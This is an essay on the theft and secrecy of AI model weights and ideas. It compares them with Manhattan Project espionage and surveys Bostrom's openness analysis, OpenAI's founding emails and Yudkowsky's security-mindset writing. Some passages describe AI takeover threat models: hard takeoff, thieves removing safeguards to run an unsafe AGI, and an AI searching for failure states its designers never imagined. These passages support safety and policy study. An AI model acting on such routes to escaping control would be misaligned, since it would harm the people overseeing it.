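The study then considers the scaling hypothesis. If it is true, the leader is ahead because it has more hardware and is willing to spend more, and there may be no secret idea comparable to implosion. Stealing ideas about algorithms would then achieve little. The study concludes that spying is likely to matter more if the hypothesis is false.

Spies could still report what data the leader uses, how it processes that data and how it assembles its computing power. The writer Gwern Branwen, a prominent supporter of the hypothesis, warned against underestimating the "tweaking and special sauce" needed to copy a large model. If governments restricted trade in chips, the details of chip manufacturing might also become worth stealing.

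The neptunium article suggests another use for spies. AI researchers publish far more papers than any laboratory can test, and a rival may have read about the decisive method without recognising it. An informant who says which published methods the leader uses could save the rival a lot of work without passing on any secret documents.

### The trained model as loot

The posted study, a short version of a longer report, does not cover theft of the trained model itself, and this omission affects its conclusion about scaling. If progress comes mainly from spending more on computing, a thief who copies the weights gets what the spending produced. In this respect, the scaling hypothesis makes espionage *more* important.

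The atomic comparison makes the omission easy to understand, because the expensive part of a bomb was the uranium or plutonium. According to Ord, the sites that produced uranium-235 and plutonium took about 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Los Alamos and other research took 8%. Soviet agents could copy the research results but not the metal. Nunn May handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 400 million times as much.

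AI models have no equivalent of this barrier. Ten thousand typed pages are perhaps 30 megabytes of text. GPT-3's weights are more than ten thousand times as large but are still easy to copy.

Gordin's doubt about the effort of checking stolen information also applies much less to weights. Soviet scientists could not be certain that the stolen design worked until they had built a reactor, extracted plutonium and set off a bomb. Someone who steals a language model can load it and ask it questions the same day. A hidden flaw planted by the owner might escape such a test, but the thief would know at once whether the model was any good. The thief also does not need a source who understands the technology, as Fuchs understood the physics, because a system administrator with access to the right folder could copy the weights.

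The older conclusion still holds in the longer term. Once the Soviets had the implosion design, they could build as many bombs as they had plutonium for. A stolen AI model, by contrast, becomes outdated when its owner trains a better one. If progress depends mainly on scaling, the thief must then steal again or find the computing power to train its own.

The atomic case also suggests how theft of model weights could undermine export controls. The 2021 study notes that Western control of uranium ore might have worked much better if spies had not shown the Soviets the plutonium route, and suggests that controls on information and on materials such as chips might reinforce each other. The argument is stronger for trained models, because denying a rival chips makes training more expensive and so gives the rival more reason to steal a finished model.

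Later writers did apply the atomic case to model weights. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against an American race to build AI far beyond human ability, citing leaks from the Manhattan Project and the difficulty of protecting weights from states. It reasons that rivals will keep up if espionage works and may turn to military force if it doesn't. By January 2026, participants in discussions that FAS (2026) summarised were treating the theft of weights as a strategic and geopolitical risk as well as a corporate security problem.

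### A weapon and a commercial product

One reader of the 2021 study was surprised that it said so little about AI's civilian uses and companies' role in developing it. The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to build a weapon, while private firms were doing the most important AI research and selling the results. The author agreed that this was a major difference and thought it changed the motives for spying. Money should be a stronger motive in a company, because people already work there for money and an employee who passes secrets to a competitor usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit rather than execution. Firms also had nothing like the government's security clearances.

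Nationalism could still motivate people to spy, and so could beliefs common among programmers, such as the view that software should be open to everyone. Another reader suggested that company spies would find it harder than governments to use blackmail or threats, but noted that this difference would disappear if a government were spying on a company.

In one case, civilian use of nuclear technology made it easier to steal. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Dutch civilian nuclear industry, where security was light because the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons to protect. He used what he learned there in Pakistan's weapons programme and later supplied other countries. An AI company that considers its model an ordinary product may likewise protect it as one, even if a foreign government sees it as more than that.

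AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that the nuclear comparison raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Participants in a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons summarised by FAS (2026) also stressed that states developed and controlled nuclear technology, while private companies overwhelmingly drive AI research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and defends it, arguing that even where a precedent doesn't fit, it can show which policies would fail and why.

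Commercial development seems to make theft harder to prevent. Ord argued that if the Americans and British could not keep their designs secret in wartime, a company would probably find it harder in peacetime. He took seriously the objection that the Soviet Union was unusual, since it had a large spy network and an ideology with followers in universities across the West, but he guessed that spying would continue to work well. He expected key ideas to leak from a project as secure as Los Alamos within two months to two years, which would leave the leading project little time to make its system safe before rivals caught up. He therefore opposed any plan to build powerful AI first and work on safety just before it reached general intelligence.

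### What discovered spies did to cooperation

Spying can also do damage when it is discovered. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would hand over all dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the plan's failure for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). In Hatz's summary of their account, the years after the war were a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and influential people considered giving up the American nuclear monopoly.

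Nunn May's spying became public early in 1946, a few months before the United States presented its plan for international control. Drawing on Zaidi and Dafoe, the 2021 study on espionage suggests that this discovery may have made such control less likely. Its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War hostility, concerns about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Other writers Hatz reviews emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

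A reader of the 2021 study doubted that spying creates much hostility, because allies spy on each other constantly and governments pretend to be offended when they catch someone. The author answered that governments expect some spying and barely react to it, but that an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive position is different. Nunn May was closer to that kind of spy than to a routine one, though this doesn't settle how much effect he had.

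Stolen information can also make the thief more hostile. In February 1945 a spy told the Soviets that the Americans and British were cornering the world's uranium, which gave Moscow evidence that its allies were acting against it.

The secrecy meant to prevent theft may also have harmed cooperation. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the Americans and British tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill refused. Ord observes that the two countries had little to lose, since Soviet spies had already obtained the technology, but he is unsure whether Bohr's plan would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe draw a broader lesson for AI policy, warning that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's ability to deliberate and undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

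### The costs of secrecy

The 2021 study suggested, partly on the basis of the race models, that AI espionage would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. People worried about that risk might therefore want to prevent spying even if they did not care which project won. The most obvious protection is secrecy, but the study expressed reservations about it because of its history.

Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is a history of nuclear secrecy in the United States, warned other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". Controls may divide researchers into insiders and outsiders even if they fail to stop a technology from spreading. He thought secrecy could be justified if others were unlikely to discover the information independently, if its possible harms greatly outweighed its benefits and if someone could control it. Algorithmic ideas often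 don't meet the first condition because different researchers discover them independently. The weights of a particular model meet it more easily, since nobody else will arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance.

Secrecy can give information away. The Soviets realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which left out implosion and other key details. Censors then removed from the second edition a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

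The author's main concern for AI was safety. Outsiders can't look for dangerous behaviour in a system they know nothing about, and a project that keeps its methods secret may also withhold what it has learned about controlling its systems. The author saw a precedent in the early Cold War, when the United States accumulated a huge thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it. Protecting a weights file need not hinder safety work in this way, because a company can secure the file and still publish its safety research.

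Vetting people can also backfire. A careful project that turns away researchers with foreign ties may send them to a less careful competitor. The United States did something similar with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom it deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations of spying. Qian went on to build missiles for China, bringing with him tacit engineering knowledge that spies would have had great difficulty transferring.

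One reader proposed that a project keep no secrets, so that spies would have nothing to steal. The author replied that giving everything away would shrink the leader's advantage even more than theft would, and might be worth it only if hostility between projects was by far the greater danger. A project could instead reveal how capable its systems were while keeping its techniques secret, so that rivals would know where they stood without spying. The reader asked how anyone would make such disclosures honest and credible.

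## Openness and secrecy: OpenAI's founding and Bostrom's 2016 analysis

In December 2015, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory and planned to keep almost no secrets. Its founders wanted an alternative to AI controlled by one company such as Google. The announcement set off a debate about how much an AI project should share. The debate is relevant to theft because thieves can only steal what a project hasn't already shared.

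In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Musk argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group would have "AI superpower". When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else. On this reasoning, someone who stole the leading company's AI and posted it online would be doing roughly what OpenAI planned to do with its own.

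Altman also told Levy that all of OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, but in private he had proposed something narrower. In June 2015 he wrote to Musk that they would have an ongoing conversation about what to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In November he proposed a bylaw, to be referred to in the researchers' employment contracts, requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

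### Scott Alexander's objection

Alexander opened his essay with a parable in which some well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, then send the instructions to every household. A bomb built incorrectly destroys the hemisphere, and the world ends within a week.

He then described AI development as a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join him. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

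The argument depends on powerful AI being hard to control and on a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to respond. Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because the main question is then who owns the AIs. He thought the founders had not shown that monopoly was a serious enough danger to justify the risk of openness if takeoff is fast and control is hard.

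*Should AI Be Open?* mentions theft twice, both times as a reason not to worry about monopoly. Its examples are the Soviet Union's theft of the plans for the atomic bomb, which the world survived, and the new versions of Windows that end up on pirate websites. Alexander did not consider how theft would affect his own argument for secrecy. Dr. Good gains nothing by withholding a dangerous program if Dr. Amoral can break in and copy it, so the argument also requires Dr. Good to have competent security.

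*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely and that early human-level systems will be hard to hide, because they will use so many resources and have to interact with the world. On this view, governments could find and stop Dr. Amoral's project. The argument is more convincing if the project has to build its system than if it has stolen a finished one, since running a model takes far less computing than training it.

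### Sutskever's email

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that linked to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), a newsletter's transcription of a court document, names the sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues.

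Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day. He summarised Alexander's argument without disputing it and wrote that OpenAI should share less as powerful AI got closer. He took OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

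The exchange became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported his charge that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, by then its close partner. OpenAI (2024) published part of the emails to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026). OpenAI chose the passage to help its defence, but the longer thread gives the same impression. Musk's one-word answer is weak evidence of what he had in mind. Sutskever's view is clear enough, and Greg Brockman, another founder, gave a similar answer to a magazine's fact-checker in March 2016. He wrote that OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

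Sutskever meant ideas when he wrote about withholding "the science". In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing. A laboratory that expects a few ideas to decide who builds AI first has little reason to think of its trained models as the main thing to protect.

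### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom took up the question in a technical report, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, did not ask whether AI should be open or closed, because a project can be open about some things and closed about others. Even the most open laboratories, he noted, did not put webcams and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow every discussion. His assessment differs by type:

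| What a project shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, but may tighten the race when advanced AI is close |
| Data | Similar to code, with added privacy problems; often useful for only one application |
| Safety techniques | Clearly good, if sharing them does not give away too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
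| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because rivals may trust the project more |

Bostrom's list does not include trained weights. He may have counted them as part of the code, since laboratories then often released the two together, but a rival with only the code must still pay for training.

He thought more openness would be beneficial in the near term because existing techniques would spread and find uses faster, but he expected this effect to be small because so much AI research was already public. Like Sutskever, he noted that openness helps a laboratory recruit. He was more worried about the long-term effects, which he sorted by two problems. The *control problem* is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the *political problem* is how to ensure that whoever has such an AI uses it for the common good.

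### Why shared code removes the option to pause

Openness could speed up AI development, leaving less time to prepare for the control problem. Bostrom thought this effect was fairly weak and was more concerned that openness would make the race closer. If all projects have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligent AI.

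A project leading a close race cannot pause without risking its lead. Bostrom supposed that some of the work on controlling an AI can only begin once the rest of the system is complete, and that this work takes six months. A project that is eight months ahead can do it and still finish first. If sharing has cut the lead to two months, a less careful team can launch its own system four months before the leader is ready. Having more teams near the front makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* criticizes OpenAI on these grounds, arguing that by sharing its results it helped create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of whom might care less about safety.

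A close race also makes it harder for a project to use safety measures that weaken its AI. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A project far ahead could accept that handicap for a while, but one with rivals just behind would lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice*, which he cites, describes a similar mechanism.

Theft of the code would shorten the lead in the same way, except that the leading project might not know it. It then couldn't allow for others having the code, as a project that publishes its code can, and might begin its six months of safety work believing it had eight months to do it.

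Bostrom also answered Musk and Altman's hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. He pointed out that having many AIs does not mean people control any of them. Competition among many humans did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Openness might even make the AIs more alike, because laboratories would build on the same code, and then one flaw could affect them all.

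### Monopoly and seizure by governments

Openness looks better for one part of the political problem because, as Musk argued, it makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But Bostrom thought it would also reduce the chance of a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. He feared that without one, nobody could stop the spread of a technology that makes attack much easier than defence. On balance, he considered the political effects of a closer race negative for anyone whose main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

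Bostrom was unsure whether openness would favour those who are already powerful. If everyone has the code, the race depends on computing power, which favours companies and states rich enough to buy it. But if hardware is plentiful and only one last idea is missing, shared code gives a small group a better chance of finding it first.

Bostrom came closest to discussing theft when he wrote about governments seizing AI projects, which he called *expropriation*. He argued that a project's openness about its capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when and where to step in and nationalise it. Openness about science and code has the opposite effect, because it spreads the technology across many places and leaves "less proprietary material to be grabbed".

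Bostrom's article in *Global Policy* does not contain the words "theft", "steal", "espionage" or "spy", and it mentions hackers only as a threat to infrastructure that relies on AI. Bostrom notes that ideas spread when staff and interns change jobs, and he uses the word "eavesdrop" for outsiders whom a laboratory has allowed to listen. He considers what a project gives away and what its own government might take from it, but not what a competitor or a foreign state might take secretly. His reasoning about expropriation still applies fairly easily to theft, since announcing what a system can do shows thieves where to look and publishing the code leaves them less to steal.

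### How much a few ideas are worth

A footnote in Bostrom's paper contains a small model of why secrecy favours large groups. He called it too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a constant rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability

*p* = 1 − e^(−*r* × *y*)

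and has found all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. If *n* researchers share everything with each other, they find ideas *n* times as fast, so the group has a given idea with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*r* × *n* × *y*)

and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The group's advantage over the lone researcher is (*q*/*p*)^*k*, which grows with the number of ideas needed.

With a rate of 0.01 over ten years, *p* is 0.095 for the lone researcher, whose chance of finding all five ideas is about 8 in a million. For a group of ten, *q* is 0.632 and the chance is about 10%. The group, with ten times as many people, is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed. If four of the ideas are already public, the lone researcher's chance is 9.5% and the group's is 63%. The group is then less than seven times as likely to succeed, which is what Bostrom meant when he wrote that openness reduces the advantage of size.

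The model can also illustrate theft, although Bostrom did not use it that way. Suppose the lone researcher steals some of the ideas from the group:

| Ideas stolen | Chance of finding the rest within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008% |
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.09% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 9.5% |

In this model, each stolen idea makes the thief about ten times as likely to succeed, but the first few still leave the thief with almost no chance. A project can therefore lose one or two secrets without creating a serious rival, but it should be much more worried after losing four, even if the fifth is safe.

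Publication differs from theft mainly in how many people benefit. A single thief with four of the ideas has a 9.5% chance of finding the last one. If the project publishes the four and twenty people work on the last one separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 86%.

The model treats an AI as only a list of five ideas. Someone who has all five succeeds immediately, without writing code or paying for computers, and all the ideas are equally hard to find. The model also cannot represent the theft of weights, which requires none of the ideas.

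### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for withholding research comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The paper concerns decisions that any one member of a group can make for everybody. Publication is a clear case, because once one laboratory has released a technique, the others can't take it back.

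Suppose several laboratories have discovered the same technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory decides independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. The laboratory that most overestimates the case for publishing determines the outcome, even if all of them are careful and mean well.

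Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concluded that someone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. A laboratory that wants to publish should ask whether others have made the same discovery and kept quiet, and whether it is the one that is mistaken. The argument is weaker if the laboratories all rely on the same evidence, because they tend to be right or wrong together and adding more of them changes little. It also does not apply if publishing really is beneficial, in which case too much deference delays something useful.

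The same problem exists inside a laboratory that has decided to keep a secret, since any employee who disagrees can leak it. The same arithmetic applies to Nevo's example of 50 employees with access to the weights. Altman's proposed bylaw would have addressed part of this problem by leaving decisions about dangerous releases to the board, but it would not have stopped an employee willing to break a contract.

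### Outsiders and safety

The main reply to arguments for secrecy is that outsiders can make AI safer if they can examine it. Bostrom pointed out that they can also help make it more powerful, so openness might speed up safety and capability work equally. The reply succeeds only if safety work benefits more from outside help.

Bostrom suggested two reasons why openness might help safety. First, developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because poor performance shows quickly, whereas a dangerous system may seem fine until it is too late. Outsiders are less likely to share the developers' optimism. Second, safety benefits everyone, so outsiders have relatively more reason to work on it than a company that earns money from capability. He presented both points as speculation. He added that a group with exceptional concern for safety might do worse by letting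 others in, but that most groups would probably believe they had such concern.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, looked for a compromise between openness and secrecy by distinguishing kinds of technical information that a project could share. She considered papers and data less dangerous to release than code, because it is hard to rebuild a program from a paper alone. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But a project could let the public check the AI's objective by publishing the code that defines it, while keeping back the code that pursues it. This would work only for an AI whose objective is written in readable code. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, and the public would learn little about that behaviour from reading the training objective.

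### What a less open project has to guard

A project that publishes everything promptly has little to steal apart from computing time, private data and unfinished work. If it stops publishing, it also has unpublished results to guard, and these become more valuable to a thief as they move further ahead of what is public.

Bostrom considered a project that starts out open and closes when advanced AI is near, which is essentially what Sutskever had proposed. Such a project could have the benefits of openness without making the final race closer, because most of what it released early would have spread by then anyway. But he thought nobody could rely on a promise to share if the project was free to withdraw it.

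Switching from openness to secrecy also creates a security problem that Bostrom did not discuss. An open laboratory has had little reason to limit who can copy its files, and it has hired people who expect to talk about their work. If it starts on security only when it stops publishing, it will be least prepared when its secrets begin to matter. Letting outside researchers examine the system for safety, as Bostrom recommended, increases the number of people who could leak it. He advised doing so only where it would not disclose too much sensitive information, but did not explain how a project could ensure that.

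OpenAI publicly moved away from openness in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. In the emails of 2015 and 2016, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had discussed what the laboratory should release, but none of them mentioned how it would prevent the theft of what it withheld.

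## Security mindset and the 2017 memo on what a safe AGI project needs

Bostrom had asked what an AI project should share. In November 2017 Yudkowsky, who had argued with Hanson about leaks nine years earlier, wrote a private memo that dealt partly with how a project could keep the rest secret. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research non-profit in Berkeley that he had founded. That month he also published two essays on *security mindset*, a way of thinking from computer security that he wanted AI developers to learn.

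### Thinking like an attacker

In *The Security Mindset*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) remembered opening a toy ant farm that contained no ants, only a card to fill in with an address and mail to the company. His friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He thought engineers concentrate on making things work, while security professionals can't help noticing how someone could make them fail.

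Several of Schneier's readers objected that any good engineer studies failure. Another reader answered that engineers mostly ask what a flood or a lightning strike would do, while security specialists expect an intelligent opponent looking for the weak point.

Yudkowsky illustrated this difference with numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and supposes that 10^100 of the about 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10^2300 chance of making the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may be able to work one out.

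### Locks and assumptions

Yudkowsky divided security mindset into two skills. The first, *ordinary paranoia*, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The second, deeper skill is trying to make a system that stays safe even if one of your own assumptions is wrong.

Coral's example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it, but then the computer has to keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may find that too. Hiding seven keys in seven places hardly helps, because someone who has found a way to read the disk will probably find them all. Coral would rather store only a *hash* of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. The computer can check a password by repeating the calculation and comparing the results, but someone who steals the file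 still can't log in.

In practice, model weights can't be protected the same way, because a computer can check a password without storing it but must read a model's weights to run it. The owner can encrypt the stored file but must then guard the key, and Amber's suggestion has the same weakness.

Coral also recommends writing down why a system is safe, using facts that someone can check. Instead of just hoping that nobody can guess the password, designers can state that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Fifty bits allow about 1,100 trillion equally likely passwords, so an attacker with a trillion guesses has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular one. Coral breaks down the limit on guesses too. If the system allows one guess per second on each connection, an attacker who keeps up 300,000 connections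 for a month can make about 780 billion guesses.

### Why the essays are mainly about designing AI

Yudkowsky's two dialogues are about the danger from the AI itself, not about someone stealing it. Coral explains that an attacker is dangerous because he searches systematically for states the designer never imagined. A powerful AI looking for ways to achieve its goal might do the same, even with no hostile person involved.

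Yudkowsky described a conversation about an AI that might improve itself overnight. The other person doubted that an AI would gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that the programmer shouldn't have to guess how fast it would improve. The system could measure its own improvement and stop after a set amount until someone had checked it, which would be safe at any speed as long as the measurement worked. He also wanted an AI to use new abilities only after an operator had approved them, so that safety would not depend on the operator pressing a stop button in time.

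The other dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is more about organisations. Amber has invested in a company building drones that will buy and sell goods on their own, and its head plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral considers the project hopeless. She doesn't believe anyone can add security at the end, and she thinks the person responsible for it needs the standing of a co-founder, because an outside adviser would have to win an argument over every precaution.

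She also warns that a careful version of a novel project will take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or at least two years longer if that is less. With the same resources, a careful team would need at least four and a half years for a project that takes a careless team three, and at least twelve for one that takes ten. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* makes this argument about competition, but it also applies to theft, because a thief can leave out the precautions.

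One reader, who had worked for a firm that advises companies on fraud, doubted that businesses are foolish to neglect security. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, accept it as a cost and stay in business. This is a good objection where the losses are small and someone can refund them. It applies to an AGI project only if the project could recover from a theft, and in the memo Yudkowsky explained why he thought it could not.

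### The six dimensions

The memo was a reply to an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed these requirements:

- **Trustworthy command:** the people with legal and practical control understand how dangerous AGI is.
- **Closure:** the project can keep its ideas and code from being released, by publication or by default.
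- **Opsec**, short for operational security: outsiders and insiders can't take what the project keeps secret.
- **Common good commitment:** the project wants to benefit everyone, in the short and the long term.
- **Alignment mindset:** someone with the deeper security skill and an understanding of AI has real authority over the design.
- **Resources:** the project has enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors.

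He described several levels of performance for each. These are the levels for closure and opsec:

| Level | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and some ideas secret. Not publishing is possible but carries a moderate personal cost. | Strangers can't wander through the building. |
| Improving | Some staff understand why secrecy is necessary and work in a closed group, with the leadership's approval. | "Your little brother" can't steal the project's work. The project encrypts its material, and members of the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements. |
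| Adequate | Everyone understands and agrees with closure. Staff learn only what they need to know. | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without a special effort. All staff pass screening like that for a government clearance. The code runs in an air-gapped server room, with cleared guards inside. |
| Excellent | No level given | Military or national-security grade |

An *air-gapped* computer has no connection to outside networks. Yudkowsky contrasted this with running the code on AWS, Amazon's service for renting computers. An air gap would make theft much harder, but it would also prevent the project from selling access to its AI online.

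He considered only the "adequate" level good enough, and a project could lose that level in a merger. If a project that screens its staff merges with one that only uses non-disclosure agreements, the combined project includes unscreened people and drops back to "improving".

In his definition of opsec, Yudkowsky listed only "code (or other information sufficient to recreate code within e.g. 1 year)" as what must not spread. A project could therefore fail at opsec without losing a file, if an employee described the design in enough detail. The memo doesn't mention trained weights, but Yudkowsky counted a running AGI as part of the intellectual property that the project must control, and for a neural network that would include the weights.

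By Coral's standards, the claim that governments can't steal the work unnoticed is closer to a hope than a fact. An inspector could check the air gap and the staff screening, but they may not be enough to make the claim true. Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos even though it had guards and vetted its staff. Yudkowsky did not claim that his adequate level would stop a government that made a special effort.

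### Threats from the project's owners

The requirement for trustworthy command also covered leaks, because an AI company's board could decide to release everything, and guarding the server room would not prevent that. Yudkowsky gave Musk as an example because Musk had apparently wanted to open-source AI with superhuman abilities in December 2015. Musk's reply to Sutskever a month later, agreeing that OpenAI could share less, was still private at the time.

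At the improving level, a contract transfers control of the intellectual property from the board to the closed research group. At the adequate level, the board understands the danger and does not object to the technical leaders being ready to erase the disks if the board ever tries to release the AI. This would protect the project from its directors but would also leave a few technical leaders with a great deal of unchecked power.

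Yudkowsky had a similar worry about military-grade security. Any organisation able to provide it could also take control of the project, and he doubted that such an organisation would be under trustworthy command or committed to the common good. He also feared how seeking such protection would affect people's thinking about AGI, and could not see how it would avoid doing more harm than good. This left a gap in his plan, because state intelligence agencies were among the thieves he feared most, and he did not trust any state to provide the strongest defence against them.

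### The argument for a year of secrecy

Yudkowsky based the levels for closure and opsec on what he considered the most likely scenario. A project has built an AGI but needs at least another year before it can safely use it for a limited task that stops anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who has the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and immediately destroy the world. If the code becomes public, someone will do so. If several governments or groups of commercial spies obtain it, they will fear each other, and at least one will probably misjudge the danger.

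This argument depends on several premises, and most of them were disputed at the time.

The argument for strict security depends on AGI being powerful enough to kill everyone if someone runs it without safeguards. If it isn't that powerful, theft may still be a commercial or military disaster, but people can recover from it. A project could then weigh the cost of security against the likely losses, as banks do with fraud.

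The danger from theft also depends on thieves being able to remove the safeguards. Yudkowsky expected a careful project to give up some of its AI's capability to keep the system easy to understand, and a thief could reverse that choice. If safety were so built into the design that removing it broke the AI, theft would give more people a safe AGI, which is close to what Musk and Altman said in 2015 that they wanted.

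The year is an estimate of how long the secret has to last. If making the AGI safe takes only a week, spies have little time to act and ordinary precautions may be enough. If it takes ten years, even very good security will probably fail at some point.

The argument holds only if at least one of the thieves is reckless. This becomes more likely as more groups obtain the code, for the same reason as in the unilateralist's curse. But a single thief as cautious as the victim might also spend the year on safety, and the main harm would then come from the closer race.

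Secrecy also achieves little if someone else will soon build AGI without stealing anything. Suppose the leading project needs 12 months of safety work and its nearest rival is 18 months behind. A leak that lets the rival finish in 6 months would be disastrous, but one that lets it finish in 14 months would not. This may be why Yudkowsky's list of what a project must keep secret includes information that would let someone recreate the code within about a year. If the rival is only 3 months behind, it will finish before the leader's safety work is done, even if nothing leaks.

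The last premise is that the AGI, once it is safe to use, can prevent later projects from causing the same disaster. Otherwise, a year of secrecy only delays the danger by a year. But an AGI that can do this gives whoever controls it a veto over everyone else's use of the technology. Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, though many people would not want a private laboratory to have such power. That power is one reason he thought opsec was of little use without trustworthy command, since good security protects a bad project equally well.

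Yudkowsky also worried that if a project's key ideas and lessons leaked, someone could build a dangerous AGI with 10% as much labour and in less time. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure, but it suggests that he expected most of the work of a safe AGI project to consist of discoveries, which a thief could use, and safety engineering, which a thief could skip. Stolen ideas save much less if computing is the main expense.

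### MIRI stops publishing by default

A year after the memo, MIRI adopted a form of closure for its own research. In *2018 update our new research directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay within the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to adopt such a policy. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the policy would at least produce evidence about its consequences.

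One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI could not predict which ideas would help others build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, and nobody can use it to make computers calculate faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. MIRI hoped to find the basic principles of safe AI, and it might take years to learn which of the two those principles resembled.

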